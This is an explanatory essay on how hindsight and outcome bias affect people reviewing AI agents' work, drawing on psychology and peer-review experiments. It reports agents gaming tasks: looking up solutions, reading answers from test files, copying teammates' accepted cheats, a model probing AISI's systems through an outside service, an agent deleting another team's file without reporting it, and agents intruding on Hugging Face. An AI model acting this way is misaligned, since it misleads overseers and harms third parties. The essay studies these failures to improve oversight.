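All three models date from 2025, and newer models have replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's agents behave. They do show that the gap between success and good conduct can be large, and that its size depends heavily on the model.

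### Shortcuts that make success more likely

In the database job, skipping the backup makes success slightly less likely, so a success is slight evidence that the agent made one. Other faults, such as looking up the answer against the rules, make success more likely. Suppose an agent solves a hard problem 25% of the time when it works honestly and 90% of the time when it looks up the answer. A reviewer who initially sees a 20% chance that the agent looks up answers should raise that to 47% after a success. An unexpectedly good result on a hard task is therefore a reason to check the log.

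In an extreme case at AISI, a setup mistake made a security test impossible to complete. The model tried so persistently to get around this that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, setting off a security alert. The attempt failed. If it had succeeded and the model had submitted the right answer, that answer alone would have shown that something was wrong, because no honest method could have produced it.

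Researchers call this behaviour cheating or reward hacking, which means passing a task's check in a way the task was not meant to allow. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, measured how often successful runs involved cheating. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 security problems, each with three versions of the instructions, and audited all 1,518 logs. With the basic instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from the test system's files. Excluding the passes that involved cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

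The basic instructions lacked the explicit ban on searching for solutions that he added later, so some of these passes broke no rule the model had been given. They were still misleading evidence of what the models could do. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, his measure of the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed by cheating.

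Kouremetis cites two earlier audits that found much less cheating. One, by the US standards agency NIST, found it in 0.3% of the logs from a set of security problems called Cybench. The other found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The figures are hard to compare because the audits covered different models and tasks, and the 0.3% is a share of all logs, not just successful runs. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but warned that its search tool may have missed others.

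Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. His method plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This gives a more dependable count of cheating, but only of cheating that uses the planted shortcuts.

Accepting work because it passes a test can also encourage more cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those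 that had seen an empty record. Where agents share their work, a reviewer who approves a cheat may give the other agents an example to copy. Rejecting the cheat is only a partial remedy, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

### Current models

The best recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8%, the top of the range, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough, and the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2%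 to 7.8%. But the differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be due to chance.

One of the scenarios closely resembles the database job. An agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only the free space would have judged the job a success.

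Gray Swan's percentages can't be compared directly with the 27% that Cao and colleagues found for GPT-5. Gray Swan counts cheating in all runs, including failed ones, whereas the 27% is a share of successful runs and includes faults other than cheating, such as leaving a customer's question unanswered. If an agent cheats in 8% of its runs and half of its runs succeed, the share of its successes that involve cheating could be anywhere from 0%, if every run with cheating fails, to 16%, if every one succeeds. A company that wants to know how many faulty runs its reviewers are accepting would have to draw a random sample of its own successful runs and read the logs.

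## How a known result changes what seems to have been foreseeable

The reviewer of the database job had the engineers' estimate that skipping the backup carried a 4% risk. Most reviewers have no such figure and must estimate how dangerous the job looked when the agent started it, usually after reading that it went well. In 1975 Fischhoff studied this kind of estimate in three experiments with Israeli students, using events whose outcomes the students were unlikely to know.

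### The war in Nepal

One of the events was a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students read in a description of about 150 words that the Gurkhas had only some 12,000 soldiers, but were brave and fought in mountains that suited their raids. They also read that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". They then used this description to estimate the probability of each of four possible endings.

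One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the passage with an extra sentence that presented one ending, different for each group, as what had really happened. Only one ending was true, so three of these groups received false information. The table gives the average estimates of the English-speaking students.

| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read that this ending happened |
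|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher average probability if they had read that it happened. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2% of the students who had read that an ending happened put its probability at 100%.

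The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Hebrew-speaking students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of the remark about cautious officers at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 among those who had read no ending. A reviewer might react similarly to a log line showing that the agent counted the records before deleting any. The reviewer might see the count as a sensible check if the deletion went well, but as too little checking if needed records were lost.

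These shifts aren't necessarily mistakes. Someone who hears that the British won has learned something about the British army, and nobody can prove what the true odds of a single war were. The results of the other two experiments are harder to excuse, because the ending had no bearing on the question the students had to answer. In the second experiment, 80 students read an ending and then tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who hadn't known it. In the third, 94 students guessed what other students, who didn't know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. Asking reviewers to consider only how the job looked to the agent at the time may therefore not help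 much.

Fischhoff calculated that reading about an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Without a backup, the database job has a 4% risk of a loss, so the odds of success are 24 to 1. If learning of the success doubled those odds to 48 to 1, the risk would seem to have been about 2%. If learning of a loss doubled the odds of a loss, the risk would seem to have been about 8%. In Fischhoff's experiments, the perceived odds rose most for unlikely endings, by a factor of up to 3.5, which would turn the 4% into about 13%.

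These figures are only an illustration, since none of Fischhoff's endings seemed more than 44% likely beforehand. But they show why hindsight bias is harder to notice after a success. A reviewer who expected the job to go well can lower their estimate of the risk by at most four points after a success, but can raise it by much more after a loss.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, describes two ways of measuring the effect. In the hypothetical design, used in Fischhoff's experiments, people who know the result answer as if they didn't, and researchers compare their answers with those of people who don't know it. In the memory design, each person makes an estimate before the event and tries to recall it afterwards.

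Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used the memory design when President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened.

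Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components:

- Memory distortion is misremembering an earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). An engineer who put the risk of the database job at 4% beforehand might later remember saying 2%.
- Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"). The reviewer thinks the job was never likely to fail.
- Foreseeability is a belief about oneself ("I knew it would happen"). The reviewer thinks they could have told in advance that the agent would manage without a backup.

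Experiments have partly separated the three components of hindsight bias, though Roese and Vohs regard the evidence as sparse. The distinction is useful because the causes seem to differ. Failures of memory mainly produce false recollections of an earlier estimate, the search for an explanation mainly produces the sense that the result was inevitable, and the wish to feel competent or avoid blame mainly affects the sense that it was foreseeable. An engineer who wrote down an estimate before the run could look it up and correct a false memory. A reviewer who starts after the run has finished has no earlier estimate to misremember, but can still find the result inevitable or obvious.

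Results seem more inevitable when they are easy to explain, especially when they end a coherent story. This may be a problem with agent reports, because a short account can easily leave out moments when the job could have gone differently. A reviewer who reads only the report may find the success more inevitable than one who reads the log, with its errors and second attempts. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers different accounts of the same run.

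### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined the results of 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations (d) across 95 studies. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the groups compared are the same size, so the two results are similar. If estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the result give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't.

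This is much smaller than the effect Aiyer and colleagues found on ratings in the heart case, but the comparison is rough because the measures differ.

Both teams found that the effect tends to be larger for almanac questions, such as the distance from Minneapolis to Chicago, than for real events and case histories. Reading an agent's log is more like reading a case history, so the average may overstate the effect on reviewers. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who were familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no such relationship.

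Specialists show these biases too. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) tested 1,729 legal professionals in two studies about a company director. Those who knew the company had gone bankrupt found the bankruptcy more foreseeable, and judged the director's actions more harshly, than those who didn't know. But Strohmaier and colleagues also cite experiments in which judges did better. In one, judges deciding whether the police had sufficient grounds for a search managed to ignore what the search had found.

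Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran a very close replication with 890 people and found a clear effect, with an average effect size (d) of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered replication with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, d was only 0.12.

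FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists another failed attempt from 2024. Its summary is worded almost identically to the Brazilian one, so the two may describe the same project. The one success and one or two failures suggest that the effect varies a good deal with the people and the material, though they don't outweigh the many earlier studies. A company's own reviewers might not shift their estimates by the 10.8 points Fischhoff found.

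### Good results and bad results

Research on hindsight in law and medicine mostly concerns failures, whereas reviewers of agent work mostly see successes. It is still unclear whether the bias is as strong after a success. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects in studies with neutral results than in studies with good or bad ones. Roese and Vohs cite several studies in which people showed less hindsight bias after bad results than after good ones, and several that found the opposite. For example, after Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did.

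One proposed explanation is that people react differently to a failure depending on whether they had any control over it. People who suffer a setback at work can protect themselves by saying nobody could have seen it coming. People who watched an election or a match have no blame to avoid, and can feel clever by saying they knew it all along.

If this is right, an engineer who set an agent running without a backup could sincerely call a data loss a freak accident, while a colleague from another department could just as sincerely say that it was obviously going to happen. After a success, the engineer has no blame to avoid and a strong motive to believe that the job was safe from the start. Developers often review the work of agents they set up themselves, so many approvals may come from people in the engineer's position.

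### From judged risk to approval

Hindsight bias can change how a reviewer rates a decision by changing how likely the result seems to have been. If an agent skipped a backup and the reviewer knows that nothing was lost, the risk seems small and the omission reasonable, whereas if data was lost, the danger seems obvious and the same omission reckless. Baron and Hershey found that a result can also change the rating directly.

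Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, tried to measure both outcome bias and hindsight bias outside the laboratory. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, they asked people in Britain and Germany how successful the Games had been, how foreseeable the outcome was, and how good the decision to choose London had been. The 282 people who gave usable answers rated each on a four-point scale. Each extra point for the success of the Games was associated with a rating of the decision about 0.6 points higher, compared with only about 0.2 points for each extra point for the foreseeability of a good outcome.

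Success and foreseeability seemed to contribute separately to how people rated the decision. People who thought the Games had gone better did not find a good outcome reliably more foreseeable, so there was no sign that success had improved the rating by making a good outcome seem more foreseeable. But everyone was judging the same Games, so Blank and colleagues could only compare people who felt differently about them. Someone who was fond of London might have rated both the Games and the decision highly for that reason.

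In *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues (2018) reanalysed three experiments in which people read about different results of the same decision. The decisions were to invest a couple's life savings, not to report a child's broken arm as possible abuse, and to pass a gun-control law. In each case, the result had a large direct effect on how people rated the decision. Changes in how likely they thought the result had been explained none of its effect on the ratings in the investment case, and at most a small part in the other two.

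The indirect route, through foreseeability, may matter more when people are deciding whom to blame. Quinn and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan on a murder case, in which foreseeability did help explain how the result affected judgments of negligence. They suggest that rating a policy doesn't involve the same sense of culpability. A reviewer may respond mostly to the result itself when asking whether a decision was good, but has to think about what was foreseeable when asking whether the agent should have known better.

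Even a large change in the judged risk does not change some decisions. Suppose losing the customer records would cost the company $100,000. The backup and trial run reduce the risk from 4% to 1%, so they are worth 3% of $100,000, or $3,000. If a success leads the reviewer to halve both estimates, the precautions seem worth only $1,500. They take a few minutes, so the reviewer should still object that the agent skipped them. A reviewer who accepts the omission is therefore probably showing outcome bias as well as hindsight bias.

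The same mistake would matter if the backup and trial run had been more expensive. At $2,000 in engineers' time, they would seem a waste after the job, even though they would have been worth the money beforehand. This may be why Christensen-Szalanski and Willham could give only a wide range for how many people might decide differently because of hindsight bias. The low end of their range is nobody, and the high end is between 7% and 27%, depending on the task and the result.

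### A precaution before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a decision of this kind with 76 students at Stanford University. The students watched a slide show with a half-hour recording about a city that has built a drawbridge. The city has to decide whether to pay an operator in winter, when boats don't use the river. An operator can prevent a flood by raising the bridge if ice or debris gets caught under it.

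Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator to prevent floods. Others heard it at a trial, after the city had not hired one and the river had flooded a bakery, whose owner was suing. Six witnesses gave practically the same evidence in both versions. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so students were told to favour hiring the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. At the trial, the judge told the students to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

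Of the 25 students at the planning meeting, 24% thought the city should hire an operator, but 57% of the 51 at the trial held the city responsible for not having hired one. The judge had warned roughly half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways events could have gone, but this made no significant difference.

The effect on the verdicts was large partly because many students' estimates were close to the limit. The most common estimates included 5% and 15%, and a student who moved from one to the other would have reversed their decision. If the precaution had been obviously worthwhile or obviously wasteful, knowing about the flood would probably have changed fewer verdicts.

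Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some students may have decided who was responsible first and then chosen a probability to match, which reverses the order the instructions intended. The average estimate was 15.9% among students at the meeting who favoured the operator and 17.8% among students at the trial who blamed the city, which is not a significant difference. A reviewer who has already decided to approve the database job might likewise estimate a low risk to justify the decision.

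A trial is also more about blame than a planning meeting is, which could explain part of the gap. Kamin and Rachlinski had no group that learned the city had gone without an operator and the winter had passed safely, which would be the equivalent of a successful agent run. Such a group would show whether learning of a safe winter lowers the share of people willing to pay for an operator below the 24% at the meeting.

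### California's claim against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Anyone who considers this allegation now knows that the attack happened. Outsiders may think the attack was more foreseeable than it was, and people who were responsible for the evaluation may think it was less foreseeable than it was. Impressions formed since July are therefore not a good guide to what people could have foreseen. Several kinds of evidence from before the attack would be better and could help settle the claim.

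The most direct evidence would be dated risk assessments that estimated how likely such an intrusion was and how much harm it could do. If OpenAI's staff had judged it likely and the company had changed nothing, that would support the state. If a careful assessment had put the chance very low, and independent experts had agreed at the time, that would support the company. Records of earlier evaluations would also help, since several near misses would have been a warning, while a long series of similar evaluations without trouble would have given some reason for confidence.

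It also matters how specific any warnings were. Many people had said for years that AI agents might do things their developers didn't intend, but a warning that agents in this type of evaluation might attack an outside company would be much stronger evidence that the intrusion was foreseeable. The court would also need to see the warnings that didn't come true. A memo that predicted the intrusion would mean less if it had been among hundreds of equally urgent memos about other dangers. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, made this point about Pearl Harbor, where the signals were obscure and had conflicting meanings before the attack, and the relevant ones became easy to pick out only afterwards.

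Whether the safeguards were adequate depends on more than how likely an intrusion seemed beforehand. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The 10% limit in the flood experiment came from this comparison. By that standard, even an unlikely intrusion could justify a cheap safeguard, and a fairly likely intrusion might not justify a very expensive one. So evidence about what safeguards were available before July, what they cost and how well they worked would matter as much as the estimates of risk.

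Documents written before the outcome don't remove hindsight bias, because people still have to interpret them. In the flood experiment, both groups had the same memorandum, in which a city commission described the danger of ice and debris and recommended considering a winter operator. The students who knew about the flood were still more than twice as likely to think the city should have hired one.

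The attack is some evidence that the probability wasn't negligible, but it is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew or could have found out beforehand. American courts disagree about whether a result is relevant to the quality of the decision that led to it, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes their treatment of this kind of evidence as "scattershot".

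## How signs of success reduce checking

In the experiments described so far, the materials stated the fault, such as the 8% risk of the heart operation or the missing bridge operator, and participants only had to judge it. A reviewer of agent work usually has to find the fault first, perhaps in a very long log, and may stop looking once the job appears to have gone well. Even a strict reviewer may then never learn that the agent made a careless decision.

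### Errors planted in a manuscript

The clearest evidence comes from scientific publishing. Before publishing a study, a journal asks other researchers, called peer reviewers, to look for faults in it. In 2008 and 2009, Emerson, Leopold and colleagues sent the reviewers of two orthopaedic journals a manuscript about a clinical trial that never took place. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) summarises the experiment in a notice, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010).

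The invented trial had 3,308 patients, according to the team's abstract in Peer Review Congress' *Organizers and Advisory Board*. All of them received an antibiotic before joint or spine surgery, and half continued taking antibiotics for 24 hours afterwards. In one version of the manuscript, one of the two treatments led to fewer infections, while in the other there was no difference. The rest of the text was identical, including the methods section and five subtle errors the team had planted, as Science News' *Journal bias* reported from Leopold's talk on the experiment. The reviewers knew that they might receive a test manuscript at some point during the year, but not which one it was or what the test was about. Of the 238 reviewers randomly assigned a version, 210 sent back a review.

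| | Treatment worked better | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, average out of 5 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |

Reviewers found only about 17% of the errors in the version where the treatment had made no difference, and 8% in the positive version.

A reviewer might reasonably think that a positive result is more worth publishing. Leopold tried to rule this out by choosing a question that surgeons were debating, so that either answer would matter. In any case, he pointed out, a dull result is no reason to give the same methods a lower score.

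It is less clear that the reviewers of the positive version searched less carefully, because the team could only count errors that reviewers mentioned. A reviewer who had already decided to recommend the manuscript might have noticed a small error and left it out, while one who wanted to reject it had a reason to list every error. Whether reviewers missed errors or left them out, the journal's editor gets a review that mentions fewer faults.

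Careless measurement or too few patients can hide a real effect, which is also a sensible reason to look harder at a study that finds no difference. But errors can produce false positives too, and the invented trial had plenty of patients.

The experiment resembles the review of an agent's run. The reviewers were doing their normal work, they read an account of a process together with its result, and a careful reader could have found the faults in the account. If engineers reacted the same way to the log of the database job, they would be less likely to notice the missing backup when the job succeeded than when it lost data.

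The cases also differ in that the surgeons had not asked for the trial, whereas the person reviewing the database job probably wanted the duplicates gone and so has more reason to welcome the result. Because no one reviewed the manuscript with its results removed, we can't tell whether the positive result made reviewers relax, the finding of no difference made them suspicious, or both.

The effect on recommendations also seemed to differ between the journals. At one, 98% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version and 71% the other. At the second, the figures were 97% and 90%, a gap that could be due to chance. The team concluded that only the first journal showed the bias, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an equal effect at both.

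Later experiments suggest that results do affect reviewers, though sometimes less strongly. In *Metascience on Peer Review*, Elson, Huff and Utz added an invented abstract to the real submissions for a psychology conference they were organising. The 127 reviewers rated it about one point higher out of ten when its result was statistically significant, though this difference was itself only just significant (p = 0.039). In *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, Neuroskeptic notes that the abstracts had at most 300 words, which may have strengthened the effect by leaving reviewers little to judge except the result. Neuroskeptic adds that these reviewers were probably more aware than most of the prejudice against studies that find nothing, which may have weakened it.

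In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024) found that a study's result can change how people interpret even a stated fact. They gave economists descriptions of studies that differed only in whether the study had found an effect. The economists thought the studies that found no effect were of lower quality and had less precise estimates, although the stated precision was the same. Journal editors were about as prone to this as PhD students. Similarly, a reviewer of an agent's work might read a log line such as "checked 50 sample records" as a thorough test after a success and as a superficial one after a failure.

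Review can still be useful. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) surveyed randomised experiments on peer review and concluded that it works fairly well for filtering out unacceptable work, but less well for ranking good work. Approving or rejecting an agent's run is mostly filtering. But Emerson and Leopold's errors were subtle, and a missing line in a log is also easy to overlook.

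### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people find faults in an agent's work when the work appears to have succeeded. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python, a programming language, to complete six short tasks with a programming agent, such as adding up the charges on members' accounts. The researchers controlled what the agent produced:

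- In two tasks the code was correct and passed a set of automated checks.
- In two tasks the code had a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but still passed the checks.
- In two tasks the code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong.

Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples, and question the agent. The code had to pass checks before they could hand in each task. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

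In the billing task, for instance, the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who tried it with a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. Nine of the twelve people whose code had this defect corrected it. In another task, the code merged classes that ran back to back in the same room, and only one person in twelve corrected it.

Overall, participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not correct the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had corrected it.

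Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each participant got:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to correct it | 4 |
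| Corrected the defect | 28 |

Participants did something beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. They commonly asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. They also often reran the supplied example, which was no use because code that handles it correctly once will do so again. A reviewer of the database job who recounts the rows and gets the right number has made the same mistake, and may feel more confident afterwards.

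The five misread results are perhaps the most worrying, because these participants had run a test that exposed the defect and could see the wrong output.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the defects they found. Spending longer didn't always lead to better results, as participants spent more time on the task with back-to-back classes (8.7 minutes on average) than on the billing task (6.1 minutes) but did far worse on it. Those who corrected defects also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with their stopping to read and think. Participants wore smart glasses and a watch, but neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably showed who would miss a defect.

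Skill in Python seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers corrected 57% of their silent defects, and the six beginners corrected 17%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did.

### How much of this is due to the pass?

The experiment measured how much people miss when there are signs of success, but not how much they would have missed without those signs, because everyone who worked on the defective code saw it pass. The tasks with visible failures are a poor comparison because their defects were more obvious, such as code that returned nothing at all. Participants in those tasks also had an explanation of the fault and could not finish without correcting it.

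People's accounts of their own habits suggest that seeing a pass led them to check less. One participant ran the checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." In earlier interviews with twelve regular users of AI, another person said they hardly looked at what an agent was doing "unless it is not working". A third said they were prompted to check properly when an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

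If a failure can jolt people into checking, the effect may wear off quickly. Participants who met a silent defect in the task straight after a visible failure corrected it in 12 cases out of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they corrected 1 out of 11. One uneventful success might therefore be enough to undo the effect of a failure. These figures are fragile, though, since the 11 cases came from only six people, and two more corrections would have raised the 9% to 27%. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, although the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for this. Taking all the tasks together, participants caught silent defects about as often before they had seen a visible failure as afterwards. (Trust that builds up over months of good runs is a separate matter, which an experiment of six tasks can't measure.)

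Telling people how they had really done was more promising. Halfway through, participants saw the true results for their first three tasks, and many learned that code they had handed in was wrong. Participants corrected 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They chose better tests and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Practice could explain part of the improvement, since everyone was more used to the tasks by then. Participants' average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

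This makes confidence a poor guide to whether someone has reviewed an agent's work properly. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, out of 5, on the task where they caught it. However, they gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

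### Tests as a guarantee

The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also treated passing tests as sufficient, and often read test results instead of code because it was much quicker. One argued that if the tests covered everything the designers wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. Several acknowledged that this depends on how good the tests are. The interviews don't show how often relying on tests misled them.

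Relying on tests is reasonable up to a point. Suppose 30% of the code an agent writes has a defect, and the tests catch two thirds of the defective code and pass all the sound code. Of every 100 pieces of code, 80 will pass, and 10 of those will be defective. A pass lowers the chance of a defect from 30% to 12.5%. That justifies spending less time reviewing the code, but probably not accepting it unread if a defect could do serious harm.

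In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, half of the code that passed at the start was defective, but participants didn't know this. Someone who was used to nine in ten passes being correct would have checked too little in the experiment, even if the same amount of checking was sensible at work. The 39% is therefore a better guide to how well people find faults that tests miss than to how much faulty code gets through in ordinary use.

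A pass is much weaker evidence about how the agent behaved than about the data, because the database job nearly always succeeds with or without a backup. A reviewer who sees a pass can reasonably spend less time testing the data, but should spend about as long looking for skipped precautions. In practice both may be part of the same review, so a reviewer who closes the log after seeing "all checks pass" does neither.

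Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues about other shortcuts that could hide a missing backup. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. If the plan for the database job included "back up the customer table", a reviewer who did this would believe the backup existed. Others skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything that seemed wrong, which catches a strange line more easily than a missing one. Some trusted the agent more when they knew less about the task. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, decided that the lines all "looked legit", and released it.

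Developers often take these shortcuts because there is so much to review. Agents produce a lot of code, and one developer said that all of it needs reviewing again after each fix, because the agent may have changed other parts too. Developers also checked more carefully when more was at stake. The person who approved every line did so because colleagues depended on that code, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype.

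### A plausible process and a wrong answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that showing people more of an agent's process can lead them to accept a wrong answer because the agent seems to have gone about the job sensibly. The obvious remedy for reviewers who look too little at the process can therefore cause the opposite error.

They ran three studies of twelve people each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the web-browsing agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. Many participants looked closely at the agent's steps only if something in the final answer seemed unlikely. One noticed that the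 agent was using an unofficial website and said this rather defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. They could always consult the full log, but each task also came with one of three kinds of summary. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, the second was a short written explanation with links to screenshots, and the third was a list of the requirements for a correct answer, each marked as met or not, along with any assumptions the agent had made.

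| Type of summary | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements list | 65% | 100% |

People were much better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones, whichever summary they had. They were worst at rejecting wrong answers when they had the flowchart, the summary that focuses most on the process. Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer at least once by saying that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical", and another that they might have taken a similar approach.

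The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 right verdicts out of 23. Each type of summary came with different tasks, so the flowchart tasks may have been harder. The participants' written responses are better evidence that a plausible process can mislead people than the gap between 39% and 65%.

A sensible plan shows that the agent understood the task, but one bad step can still make the answer wrong. In the database job, the agent might have looked for records with matching names, listed them, deleted the extra copies and counted the rows. A flowchart of those steps would look fine but would not show that 300 of the deleted records belonged to different people with the same name, because the mistake was in how the agent carried out one step. Participants in the study also used the process to catch errors, so hiding it would not have helped. One recognized a wrong answer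 by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which was one of the requirements.

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a screen that combined the requirements list with the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people judged four answers on this screen and four on the older one, and half of the answers were wrong. They judged correctly 77% of the time with the new screen and 73% with the older one.

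That small improvement came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers, none with the new screen compared with two with the old one. The published figures imply that they accepted the same number of wrong answers with each screen, 11 of 24. When they caught an error, they did so faster with the new screen, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident about it with the new screen, at 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7 compared with 3.6. With only 11 such verdicts per screen, the true increase in confidence could be very large or close to zero.

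The ticks on the list may have contributed to this. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's log recorded it as met, even if the log was wrong, so a reviewer could see a row of green ticks that repeated the agent's mistakes. A tick would be more useful if it were based on something other than the agent's account. For the database job, that could be a search for the backup file.

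The agent in the second study ran on GPT-4o and the one in the third on GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced both. Better models should make fewer mistakes like guessing a ticket price, but reviewers won't necessarily catch more of the mistakes that remain, which may look even more reasonable.

### Missing steps behind a correct result

In all of these experiments with agents, the fault people had to find was a wrong result, so the studies tested whether reviewers catch false successes. Outcome bias in the strict sense concerns corrupt successes, but nobody in these studies had to review one. Cao and colleagues found that corrupt successes can make up a large share of successful runs.

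These results might not carry over to skipped precautions such as backups. A reviewer can find a false success by trying the code on a new example and seeing it fail, but can't find a skipped backup that way, and may do even worse than the 39% in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. But a company can put "made a backup" on a list of requirements, and looking for one specific entry in a log is easier than working out which unusual input might break a program.

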